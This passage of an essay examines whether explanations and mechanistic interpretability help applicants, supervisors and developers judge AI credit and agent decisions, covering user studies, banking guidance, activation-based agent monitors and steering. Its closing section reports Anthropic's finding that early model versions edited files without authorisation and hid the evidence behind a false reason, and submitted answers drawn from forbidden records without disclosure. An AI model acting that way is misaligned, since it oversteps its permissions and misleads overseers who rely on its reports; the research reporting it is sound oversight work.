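Earlier experiments had already cast doubt on whether explanations make people better at judging a model critically. Belton and colleagues compare their results with those of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, who found in 2021 that showing people more information about a model could make its mistakes harder to detect. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes another 2021 experiment, in which Bansal and others tested more than 1,500 participants. People who got an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong, and their final decisions were no more accurate.

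Some studies measure whether people feel fairly treated. In 2018, Binns and others found that perceptions of justice depended less on the style of explanation than on the situation in which the algorithm was used. In a smaller experiment with 160 participants, Dodge and others found that the type of explanation did affect how fair people thought a decision was. Neither result is strong evidence about whether explanations help people contest a refusal, because a bank could send letters that everyone considers fair without correcting any of its mistakes.

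Technical training doesn't seem to stop people from misusing explanations. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which machine learning practitioners trusted explanation tools too much in their own work and used them for purposes the methods don't support. It also cites evidence that ordinary users misread highlighted areas of an image as the cause of a model's output when the model hadn't relied on them. With language models, explanations made trust more appropriate in some studies and inflated it in others.

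Some results also favour explanations. The survey mentions a 2013 study in which 17 non-experts understood a recommendation system better after learning about its whole prediction process. But the sample was tiny, and the study concerned understanding, which the FCA's participants also gained.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision beyond what people can do without it, and applies this test to data from earlier experiments. People were not very good at detecting deception on their own, so explanations could help them a lot. When people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little that they didn't already know, which would explain why their answers hardly improved.

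By this standard, "your debt is too high" is of little use to an applicant who already knows what they owe and suspects that this was the problem. "We recorded your debt as £20,000" is very useful if they really owe £12,000, and so is "your address lowered your score", which they had no way of knowing. The standard is a sensible guide to what a letter should contain, but it measures only the most an explanation could achieve. In the FCA's experiment, people did worse when they were given the rule, even though it contained true and relevant information.

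### Lay people and mechanistic tools

All these experiments either explained decisions in terms of inputs and outputs or used a model simple enough to read. Far fewer experiments have given mechanistic tools to people who aren't researchers.

Lincroft and colleagues built a web page where anyone can do activation patching on a large language model. The page shows the model's layers as a grid of words. A user can drag a cell from a run about the Eiffel Tower onto a run about the Colosseum and see the model's answer change from Rome to Paris. In a study of 61 non-experts, 32 used this tool and 29 used a popular website that teaches how such models are built. Everyone then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

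The comparison of scores was inconclusive because the study was too small to rule out a modest advantage for either tool, and Lincroft and colleagues do not call the two equal. They did find a large difference in behaviour, with 21 of the 32 people who had the patching tool trying prompts of their own, compared with one of the 29 others. The people with the patching tool also found the session less mentally demanding.

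Lay people can run a causal experiment on a network, and some seem to enjoy it, but drawing a conclusion from it is harder. In an earlier workshop, Lincroft and colleagues gave 13 philosophy graduate students a related tool. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but one wrote that they were "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". This doubt was justified, because a patching experiment on a single pair of prompts doesn't support general claims about a model. A refused applicant with the same tool would face the same difficulty, and would also need to know whether their finding made the refusal wrong.

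In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested something closer to a practical decision. They asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that offers emotional support. Some participants started chatting as soon as they had written their instructions. The others first saw a chart of how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic (inclined to flatter) the chatbot was likely to be. To make the chart, the researchers computed a direction in the model's activations for each trait, in the same way as for steering, and measured how far the user's instructions pushed the model in that direction.

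People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot significantly more, but they didn't revise their instructions more often. That should worry anyone who hopes such displays will make people more careful. A warning about a badly designed chatbot should lower trust in it, and average trust can't show whether people trusted the right chatbots. The chart also showed users readings of varying quality together. When the researchers tested the readings on artificial instructions written to express a trait to different degrees, they tracked empathy and toxicity well, but hallucination (making things up) much less well.

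Karny and colleagues also report that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 analysable traits, and take this as evidence that people need such tools. But they compared participants' guesses with the readings from the activations, not with the chatbots' later behaviour, so some of the apparent misjudgements may have been errors in the readings.

### Guessing when an internal feature activates

Most human studies of mechanistic interpretability test whether people can predict when an internal feature will activate. This checks whether the feature, or its description, makes sense to them, which is a much narrower question than whether an explanation helps them judge a decision.

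*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe the internal features that sparse autoencoders find. Training rewarded descriptions that led to texts that activate the feature. In the human test, three people each read descriptions of 50 features. For each description, they had to pick which of two texts strongly activated the feature, when the other didn't activate it at all. Someone guessing would get 25 right on average.

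| Source of the description | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, a public library of internal features (default descriptions) | 31.00 |
| Activation Oracles, models that answer questions about activations | 31.67 |
| GPT | 37.33 |
| Claude | 40.67 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |

A good description helps with this task. With the default descriptions, scores were not much better than chance, even though the descriptions read well. In one of He and colleagues' examples, an existing description linked a feature to verbs ending in "-s", but the feature seems to respond to film titles containing the word "Hates". A lay reader cannot tell which description is right. With three raters, the exact scores mean little, but the gap between the best and worst descriptions is large.

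In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether people could recognize what activates a feature without reading a description of it. Raters saw five short texts, four of which activated the feature, and had to find the odd one out. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts were those that activated the feature most strongly. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. About one feature in seven was close to meaningless to them. The raters were the authors, so these figures show what experts can do with a small language model they know well.

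People who can name a feature may still struggle to predict how strongly it will activate. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, showed 16 people images that activated two features of a vision model, and most correctly named them as "branches" and "water". They then had to predict how strongly each part of some new images would activate the feature. Their average correlation scores were about 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no correlation. A language model that read captions of the images scored 0.66 and 0.88. Two features are far too few to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to treat a label that people recognise as proof that they know what a feature does.

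These tests are reasonable for researchers checking the quality of their descriptions, but they don't show that the descriptions would help an applicant, an inspector or a judge. Suppose a large credit model has an internal feature labelled "over-indebted applicant", and people can predict perfectly when it activates. If an applicant's credit file wrongly shows a debt of 20 instead of 12, the feature activates, as its label suggests it should. Someone could score perfectly on He and colleagues' test and still conclude that the refusal was correct. In the district example, the label would be accurate, but the most objectionable part of the decision would be elsewhere in the model.

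In November 2026, Lincroft and colleagues reviewed the research on how users engage with interpretability tools. They concluded that almost all the evidence comes from non-mechanistic methods, and that researchers haven't addressed whether non-experts can engage productively with mechanistic explanations. The review may have missed some studies, but none of the experiments described here tested whether a mechanistic finding helps anyone conclude that a particular decision was wrong.

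### An experiment that would settle the point

Barez and colleagues propose a simple measure of whether an explanation helps people predict a model:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

For contesting decisions, two changes are necessary. The outcome should be a correct judgement about the decision, and the comparison should be with the best ordinary explanation, since the law already entitles applicants to something:

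judgement utility = P(correct judgement | mechanistic account) − P(correct judgement | plain reasons)

The FCA's researchers came close to measuring this for a decision tree. For the refusal that relied on one variable, 59% of people judged correctly with the rule and 71% without it, so the rule's utility was −0.12.

A better experiment would use a credit network too large for anyone to read, with faults that the researchers had planted. Some refusals would be correct. Others would result from a mixed-up credit file, a deduction for the applicant's district, or a penalty that affects only people with very high incomes. The participants should be people who have recently applied for credit, and each would get one of four letters:

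1. the decision alone;
2. plain reasons, which the researchers have checked by rerunning the model;
3. the same reasons, plus a verified mechanistic finding in everyday language;
4. the same reasons, plus technical-sounding text of the same length that says nothing useful.

The fourth letter tests whether a mechanistic account impresses people just by looking scientific. The survey of explainable AI mentions a study with 60 participants in which meaningless explanations made it harder for people to see how well a system was performing. If the third and fourth letters raise trust equally and neither improves judgement, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are right to worry about unearned authority. If only the third helps people challenge wrong refusals, without also leading them to challenge correct ones, applicants benefit from mechanistic findings.

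The researchers would have to report correct and wrong refusals separately, because average accuracy can rise even when an explanation does harm. Suppose 90 of every 100 refusals are correct, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept a refusal, whether it is correct or wrong. This adds nine correct judgements and one missed mistake, so average accuracy rises by eight points. But the people whose refusals were wrong, who are the ones who needed the explanation, are only worse off. The researchers should also record whether people give a reason that a bank would have to act on.

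Such an experiment is practical with applicants. The FCA's researchers planned for 2,215 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five points. Inspectors are much harder to recruit. With 100 in each group and one case each, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more, so each inspector should examine several models. Both groups could run the models as often as they liked, but only one would also get a specialist's report on the internals. Both would need the same total budget, including the specialist's fee, because money spent on analysing activations could otherwise pay for more testing. The score would be the number of planted faults they found, minus some penalty for faults they reported in sound models.

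Correct answers are harder to define for judges, but researchers can test whether judges give a mechanistic finding the right weight. They could give judges a case file about the £220,000 earner whom a bank refused because of the unit k, and give half of them an expert's report on k as well. In one version of the file, both sides agree that the refusal was a mistake and that nobody tested the model on high incomes, and they dispute only whose job it was to do so. The report has no bearing on that dispute, so it shouldn't change the judges' rulings. In the other version, two companies built different parts of the model, a contract makes each liable for faults in its own part, and the report identifies the part that caused the refusal. Judges who read the report in this version should rule differently from those who didn't.

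## What supervisors ask firms to show

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on inspectors, but financial supervisors, who check that banks and insurers operate safely, already examine many models. Their guidance shows what they accept when neither they nor the bank can say how a model works.

Model risk management is supervisors' term for the controls that banks and insurers apply to the models they use. Experts who didn't build a model validate it, staff document its assumptions and limits, and someone monitors it in use. A supervisor mostly checks whether the firm did this work and did it well.

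### Rules that imply explanation without mentioning it

In a September 2025 paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mention explainability, but a bank probably couldn't follow the others without explainable models. Many expect the board and senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it. Developers have to document its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and independent validators have to judge whether its design is sound. The 2011 US guidance adds that staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when a result makes no sense.

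A validator can do this for the two-line loan model in an afternoon. They read the formula for h, ask why debt below half of income doesn't count, and notice that someone with no income gets the loan. The developers of a large network can document its training data and design, but a validator who reads all the documentation still won't know what rule the network learned.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the demand for explanation is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain. Under the guidelines, banks should apply more controls to riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain will probably get a high risk rating if the bank uses it for something important.

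In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, half of the firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used because they relied on models from outside companies. Guidelines disagree about how firms should handle such models. Japan's allow firms to validate them with the best information available. The 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how much the output changes). The Emirati standards treat an outside model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it, which, taken literally, would rule out every large language model on the market.

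### Doubts about the available methods

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues share the common concern that explanations from SHAP, LIME and similar methods can be unfaithful, unstable, or plausible but misleading. They add that an explanation may not hold for a wider population, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

The lack of an agreed measure of explanation quality is probably the most serious problem for a supervisor. An inspector who gets two different explanations of the same refusal has no agreed way to choose between them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still want banks to use explanation methods on models they can't read directly, and suggest using several at once because one may not be informative enough.

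Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss mechanistic interpretability in a short passage on large language models. They say Anthropic's attribution graphs, which partially trace the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku turns a prompt into a response, offer "a glimpse" of the model. They don't recommend that supervisors ask banks for such graphs. That seems sensible, since a graph describes what happened on one prompt and a supervisor wants to know about thousands of customers. A bank that rents its language model also usually can't see the activations needed to make a graph.

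They also warn against relying on the reasoning that newer language models write out before they answer, because it may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. So a bank can't explain that conclusion just by filing the written reasoning.

### Tolerating models that nobody can fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors should sometimes let a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and the shortfall would have to be limited. In return, the bank would accept extra safeguards:

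- frequent tests, some of them by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results;
- continuous monitoring of its outputs;
- stricter control of data and more human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which automatically stop the model in extreme or unexpected conditions;
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it turns out to be flawed.

The paper is more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, since an error there could leave the bank unable to absorb its losses. For those, it suggests allowing complex models only for some kinds of exposure, or setting a stricter floor under the results. The proposal is the authors' own and doesn't commit the Bank for International Settlements.

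The argument for allowing complex models is that a ban would also do harm. If a complex network predicts missed payments much better than a readable formula, banning it means more bad loans and probably more refusals of people who would have repaid. But the bank has to show that the improvement is real. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest making developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. They also mention a report in which Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute question whether complex models always predict better. If a complex model doesn't predict better, there is no trade-off and the bank should use the readable one.

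Measuring a model's performance by repayment can also hide harm to refused applicants, because the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. A model can therefore have excellent repayment figures while turning away many good customers. A supervisor who grants a waiver based on those figures would do more to protect the bank's money than its applicants.

### More detail for inspectors than for customers

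The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards for insurance supervision, published advice on AI in July 2025. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, insurers should be able to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially when they affect consumers or the insurer's solvency. The depth of the explanation should depend on the recipient, and auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do.

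This is the clearest official support for giving different audiences different explanations, but it doesn't imply that the inspector's version has to be mechanistic. The tools the association names are Shapley values and LIME. If these aren't good enough for a high-risk system, it suggests that the insurer consider a simpler model. For highly complex systems that nobody can explain to the desired level, it suggests human oversight and guardrails such as tighter data management. A system that is unreliable in unexpected conditions should fail safely or hand the case to a person.

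The association's advice on what to tell customers is less convincing. One of its examples is a statement that a premium depended mainly on driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). A similar statement about the toy loan would give income and debt 50% each and mislead the applicant in the same way as the Shapley values behind it.

National authorities differ in how directly they address explanation:

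| Authority | Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's banking supervisor | Guideline E-23, final version September 2025, due to take effect in May 2027 | The 2023 draft expected validators to make sure that the people concerned can understand the model |
| UK Prudential Regulation Authority | Principles for banks, 2023 | Banks count poor explainability as part of a model's complexity, and tell users about the model's merits and limits |
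| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency | Customers can ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review |
| EU insurance and pensions authority | Opinion on AI, August 2025 | Insurers match their controls to the riskiness of each use |

None of these authorities requires firms to examine weights or activations. Under the British definition, explainability is how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, so an account of a circuit that only specialists could follow wouldn't make a model much more explainable. Singapore's authority found in 2024 that there were no established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI, so a bank there could hardly have met a demand for such explanations.

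### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise American banks replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The agencies say that validators should assess whether a model is conceptually sound. This means evaluating the theory behind some models, but the agencies write that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

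That phrase allows mechanistic evidence but doesn't favor it. The agencies don't say which measures they mean, so a bank could offer a Shapley chart or a verified circuit, or compare the model with others instead.

The toy model would count as a model under this guidance if the provider trained it on past borrowers. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules only when they aren't based on statistical, economic or financial theory. The guidance might not apply to the bank, because it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

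The agencies also exclude generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software). They call these "novel and rapidly evolving" and let each bank choose suitable controls. So the guidance covers a conventional credit network but not a language model that reads the application and recommends a decision, even though the language model would be much harder to explain.

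The guidance isn't binding, even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices, so ignoring the guidance altogether is risky. A bank must also give refused applicants accurate reasons, whatever its supervisor thinks of its model validation.

*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same guidance and withdrew several older documents. One was a 2021 handbook that told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when they rated a model's risk. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, the bank had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its particular use. SR 26-2 is less specific about explainability, so American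 supervisors now ask for less explanation in their written guidance than they did five years ago.

### Filling the gap for generative AI

In the April bulletin, the OCC said that the agencies would publish a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, covering generative AI and agents. They don't appear to have done so by early December 2026. But PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations.

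In September, the state bank regulators' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so this may matter more in practice than the federal guidance for large banks. Later that month, state attorneys general urged Congress to bring AI agents under closer control (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

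The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announced a framework for examiners that partly fills the gap. ("Super intelligence" is a term from a recent executive order and here just means AI.) The OCC's framework (2026) applies mainly to the generative AI and agents that SR 26-2 leaves out, and lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may look at.

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure increase, with technical sophistication mattering less. A simple program that can move money could need tighter control than an advanced model that only helps staff write internal drafts. This is a good principle, and it makes the inside of the model less important, because an examiner can check an agent's permissions to see whether it can transfer money.

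*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one of many risk factors in the framework. Others include the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, how sensitive the data are and how independently the system acts. Banks may name accountable executives, have a person approve outputs before use, or have the system monitored by someone with a practical ability to step in. These measures are optional, since the framework creates no new obligations for banks.

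The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. It evidently considers this enough to take responsibility for a document, without an account of how the model wrote it.

When the AI is an agent, a record of what happened may be more useful than any explanation of the model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance will depend more on reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting its written reasoning. Such a record would show whether an agent that recommended refusing the loan had opened the applicant's credit file, but if it hadn't, the record wouldn't show why.

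### Monitoring an agent from the inside

Tatsat and Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays writing in a personal capacity, want to fill in that missing part. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) argued that mechanistic interpretability could help banks meet regulators' demands, but acknowledged that few had adopted it. In a second paper with the same main title (2026), they built a monitor for agents and tested it on public data.

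Suppose the lender has an agent prepare loan files. It should fetch the applicant's debt from a credit agency before recommending anything. If it skips this step, an ordinary log reveals the mistake only afterwards. Tatsat and Shater's monitor reads the model's activations just before each step and works as follows:

1. It averages the activations over the last 32 tokens (short pieces of text) at several layers of the model.
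2. Sparse autoencoders convert these averages into a long list of internal features, z.
3. A probe computes the probability that the step requires a tool, p = σ(w·z + b). The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Another probe rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk.

The bank could then allow the step, send it to a person or block it. Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on two models with public weights and compared the results with those from probes that read the raw activations without the autoencoders. The last row of the table follows from their published counts.

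| Share of correct answers | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Is a tool needed? (internal features) | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Is a tool needed? (raw activations) | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| How risky is the call? (internal features) | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| How risky is the call? (raw activations) | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| How risky is the call? (always answering "low") | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The tool-need probe clearly detects something, since about half of the steps needed a tool. It flagged about three quarters of the steps where GPT-OSS failed to call a tool it needed. It also raised many false alarms, flagging 23% of the steps that needed no tool.

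The risk probe's 90% accuracy overstates how useful it is, because most calls are low-risk and a monitor that always answered "low" would score nearly as well. In the GPT-OSS test, the probe rated 17 of the 69 high-risk calls as low-risk, and a supervisor would care most about those 17.

### What an inspector could check in it

An inspector could check the accuracy figures, because the models, autoencoders and test data are public and an outside expert could repeat the work. Some checks need only simple arithmetic. Tatsat and Shater give the GPT-OSS risk probe a score of 0.64 in their main results, on a measure that weights the three risk levels equally, but 0.70 in an appendix. The correct score, calculated from their published counts, is 0.70. Validators are meant to find such errors, though this one is harmless and makes the method look worse than it is.

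An inspector could also question the risk levels. Tatsat and Shater assigned them using a scheme they call heuristic, based on keywords in the names and functions of tools. It put 920 tools in the low category, 27 in the medium and 21 in the high. The risk probe on internal features matched the expected levels less than half the time when it was applied to a different benchmark without retraining. In one trading example, it rated all five steps as high-risk. Placing an order was high-risk, but another step only looked up account information, and staff who get a warning at every step will soon stop reading them.

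The internal features are harder to assess. Tatsat and Shater prefer them to raw activations, despite the lower accuracy, because an auditor can look up which features caused a warning. This works quite well for Gemma's risk probe, where all five top features listed have labels about passwords, accounts or logging in. But the top features of the GPT-OSS tool-need probe include "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements". An auditor who reads that a warning came from "legal and formal language" learns very little about why the agent didn't open a credit file. The labels come from a language model, and Tatsat and Shater don't treat them as definitive.

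The paper gives an inspector no evidence that these features caused the agent's behaviour. Tatsat and Shater tested the top features' importance by setting them to zero and running the probe again. Removing ten features changed four of the probe's answers on ten GPT-OSS steps, while removing 200 changed only one on ten Gemma steps. These edits changed the probe's input but did not affect the model's own run. The experiment therefore shows which features the monitor relies on, as Tatsat and Shater make clear, and they leave the question of what caused the agent's behaviour to later work. By the definition that Barez and colleagues use, the method is a way of monitoring a model from inside but not yet a mechanistic explanation of its decisions.

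There is also a simpler alternative for the loan file. If the bank knows that every recommendation requires a credit check, its software can block any recommendation without one, which catches every omission and needs no probe. The monitor would be more useful where nobody can list the necessary steps in advance. Tatsat and Shater rate the predictive strength of monitors that read only outputs and logs as "limited", but they didn't test one. A supervisor should therefore ask the bank to compare its monitor with one of these before accepting that access to the model's internals adds anything.

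A bank can use this method only if it has access to the model's activations. With a closed model from an outside company, it would have to persuade the company to run the monitor or supply the data.

### Do the rules for frontier models go further?

The rules for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) don't clearly cover a language model's internal workings, though bank supervisors might reasonably leave those to whoever regulates the developer.

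The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Its transparency chapter includes a form listing the information that developers must share, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think partly helps firms that depend on outside models. This information is documentation rather than mechanistic findings. The code's safety chapter calls for developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them using methods such as benchmarks and adversarial testing. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments.

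A developer could include mechanistic evidence in such an assessment, but neither text makes it a general requirement for releasing a model. This is consistent with the mismatch Seth and Sankarapu found between what governments want to know and what outside evaluators get to see. A bank therefore can't yet rely on a regulator's assessment of a model's internals.

### What supervisors accept instead of a mechanism

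The usual substitutes are tests against real outcomes, comparisons with other models, limits on use, and named people who are accountable for the model. The second loan model shows how much each can help. Its unit k makes it refuse a debt-free customer who earns £220,000.

Testing against outcomes would probably miss this. SR 26-2 recommends comparing a model's outputs with what happened, but the customer didn't get a loan, so there are no repayments to compare. The bank could lend to a small random sample of the people its model refuses and see how many repay. That would cost money and, with so few very high earners, it might take years before the bank learned anything about k.

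Benchmarking works better. If the bank runs both loan models on the same applicants, this customer scores 50 on one and 30 on the other, and the validator can see from the disagreement where to look. This works only if the test file includes some high earners, real or invented, and the challenger model doesn't share the fault, which it might if both models learned from the same past borrowers.

A limit on use may protect the customer best. If the bank validated the model only on incomes up to £200,000, it can send applicants with higher incomes to a loan officer. The customer then gets a sensible decision even though nobody has discovered k. SR 26-2 suggests similar limits when a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, and warns that using any model beyond its original purpose adds risk.

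Limits on a model's use only work for conditions the bank can recognise in advance. A limit based on income is easy to enforce because income is a number on a form. A language model might instead go wrong on an unusual turn of phrase, or behave differently when it detects a test, and the bank can't write limits for such conditions if it hasn't thought of them. A mechanistic finding could help a supervisor by suggesting which condition to test or restrict, and the supervisor would then want to see the test.

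Naming the people responsible answers the question that k left open, though it doesn't help anyone find k. SR 26-2 recommends that banks identify who is responsible for each important activity, from development through validation to monitoring. Under the British principles, a senior manager should take overall responsibility for model risk. If the bank's records name the person who had to approve the range of incomes in the test file, the customer's complaint can go to that person. But SR 26-2 isn't binding, so an American bank that keeps no such record hasn't violated it.

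## What mechanistic tools have found and fixed for developers

People who doubt that applicants or supervisors need mechanistic findings usually accept that developers do. Developers have full access to the model, can follow a technical account, and can check it by trying a repair, so if mechanistic tools don't work for them, they are unlikely to work for anyone else.

Mechanistic tools work very well in the loan example, because h shows at a glance why the model lends to people with no income. But that toy model has only one unit. In large models, developers have used the tools to notice things that were hard to see in the outputs, though they have repaired far fewer faults this way.

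### An agent that presses buttons that don't exist

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to explain why an AI agent that uses websites often attempted actions that weren't available. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model with public weights, and worked on live sites. At each step it received a task, a summary of the page and a list of the available actions, with firm instructions to choose from the list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when the task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed, although it could have clicked a link marked "Shop".

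The researchers trained a probe to predict the fault from the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen faulty case higher than a randomly chosen sound one 80% of the time. This is clearly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, but well short of the 0.95 that Seth and Sankarapu would require of a probe in a safety case.

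A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, so its weights define a direction that runs roughly from "valid" to "invented". Steering pushes the other way. The researchers computed

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

where w holds the probe's weights and σ the usual spread of each activation, and added αv to the activations while the model ran. At the best setting, this corrected 85% of the invented actions and turned 7% of the valid ones into inventions.

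The 85% fix used a different probe from the one that scored 0.80. It read the activations as the model began to write its choice of page element. Steering at the end of the prompt, where the early warning came from, never corrected more than 41.5%.

Both rates matter because valid actions are twice as common as invented ones. Out of 1,000 actions, 326 are invented before steering. Steering leaves 15% of those (about 49) and breaks 7% of the 674 valid ones (about 47), so the number of invalid actions falls from 326 to about 96. The last column of the table repeats this arithmetic for other settings, using the rates that Aghzal and colleagues report. They didn't measure these totals.

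| Intervention | Inventions corrected | Valid actions broken | Inventions per 1,000 actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 326 |
| Best adjustment of components | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| Steering, strength α = 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 100 |
| Steering, strength α = 40 | 85% | 7% | 96 |
| Steering, strength α = 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% | 370 |
| Steering, α = 40, new prompt format | 58.1% | 7.0% | 184, if inventions are as common in the new format |

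A cautious developer might well prefer a strength of 20, which does almost as well overall and breaks fewer than half as many valid actions. Steering at a strength of 60 does more harm than good.

The 85% is less certain than it looks. The published percentages match 35 successes in 41 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%. The 85% is also the best result from 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and picking the best of many tends to overstate the true rate. "Valid" only means that the action was on the list, so a steered agent that clicks "Careers" while looking for a Tesla counts as corrected.

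### A repair without an explanation

Aghzal and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that cause the fault, with much less success. Language models of this type consist mainly of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The best of several dozen adjustments tripled the output of all the attention heads in one layer and halved the output of three feed-forward layers, but it corrected only 8.9% of the inventions.

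The researchers could easily make the model fail by amplifying a single feed-forward layer tenfold, but it then produced garbled strings, whereas the text it made up without intervention consisted of sensible phrases such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Damaging a component can show that the model depends on it, but not that the component causes the fault the developer wants to fix.

Activation patching showed that the list of available actions influenced the inventions, but not which property of the list was responsible. In half of the valid steps, the agent also had another source, because it had used the same page element before and could copy it from its own history even when the researchers corrupted the list.

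Patching works best on two runs that differ in one known way, like the refused applicant and the typical one. An agent's runs rarely come in such pairs. When the researchers created pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen, the model invented a replacement only 38% of the time. By the next step, the two runs chose the same action in only 28% of cases, so there was little to compare.

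A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 internal features didn't help either. The features that best separated invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted words unrelated to the fault. Aghzal and colleagues think this is because the autoencoder was trained on ordinary text rather than on text from agents performing tasks.

They did find part of an explanation. By translating the later layers' activations into the words those activations would produce, they saw the model converge on generic labels such as "Search", "Enter" and "Find". Apparently it infers what kind of button the task calls for and outputs that label, whether or not the page has such a button.

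When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a standard data format, to a numbered list, the same steering corrected 58.1% of the inventions. The direction they had found evidently depended on the prompt's format as well as on the fault.

A fix can therefore work without a full explanation. In the toy model, a developer who wants the refused applicant approved can subtract 2.5 from h on every run without knowing what h means. This also approves everyone else whose h lies between 2.5 and 5, and the developer won't know who those people are or whether the bank should lend to them.

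Such a fix may be good enough for someone shipping a product, provided they retest it after every change to the prompt. It isn't a good basis for vouching for the model in new conditions, because nobody can predict which changes will weaken the fix.

### What Anthropic saw inside its own models

Developers of the largest models rarely publish how they debug them, but some details appear in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released in April only to selected partners, has a long section on the model's internals. Most of that section concerns earlier versions of the model, some of which behaved worse than the final one.

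Anthropic monitored the model during training in several steps:

1. It trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and picked out internal features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being tested.
2. It sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set.
3. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded the uninteresting ones, for example where the model was only reading about deception.
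4. People reviewed the most worrying cases.

One flagged case revealed an ordinary bug. A training task required the model to delete some files, but somebody had forgotten to provide the tool for it, so the model emptied the files instead. An internal feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. This was useful whether or not the model felt guilty, because the task was rewarding the model for working around an apparent restriction, and the final output, a correct solution, showed no sign of a problem.

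Anthropic reports that it sometimes corrected training problems the monitoring revealed. It never rewarded or penalised the model directly for its internal features, a restraint Amodei had recommended.

Some of the most striking cases involve concealment. In one, an early version of a model found an unauthorised way to edit files and arranged for the evidence to be removed afterwards. It gave a harmless technical reason for the clean-up, but features associated with concealment and manipulation were active as it worked. In another, the model found the answer to its task in records it had been told not to read, then submitted that answer without saying where it came from. Finding the answer was probably an accident, since no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed it. Features associated with cheating became active only afterwards.

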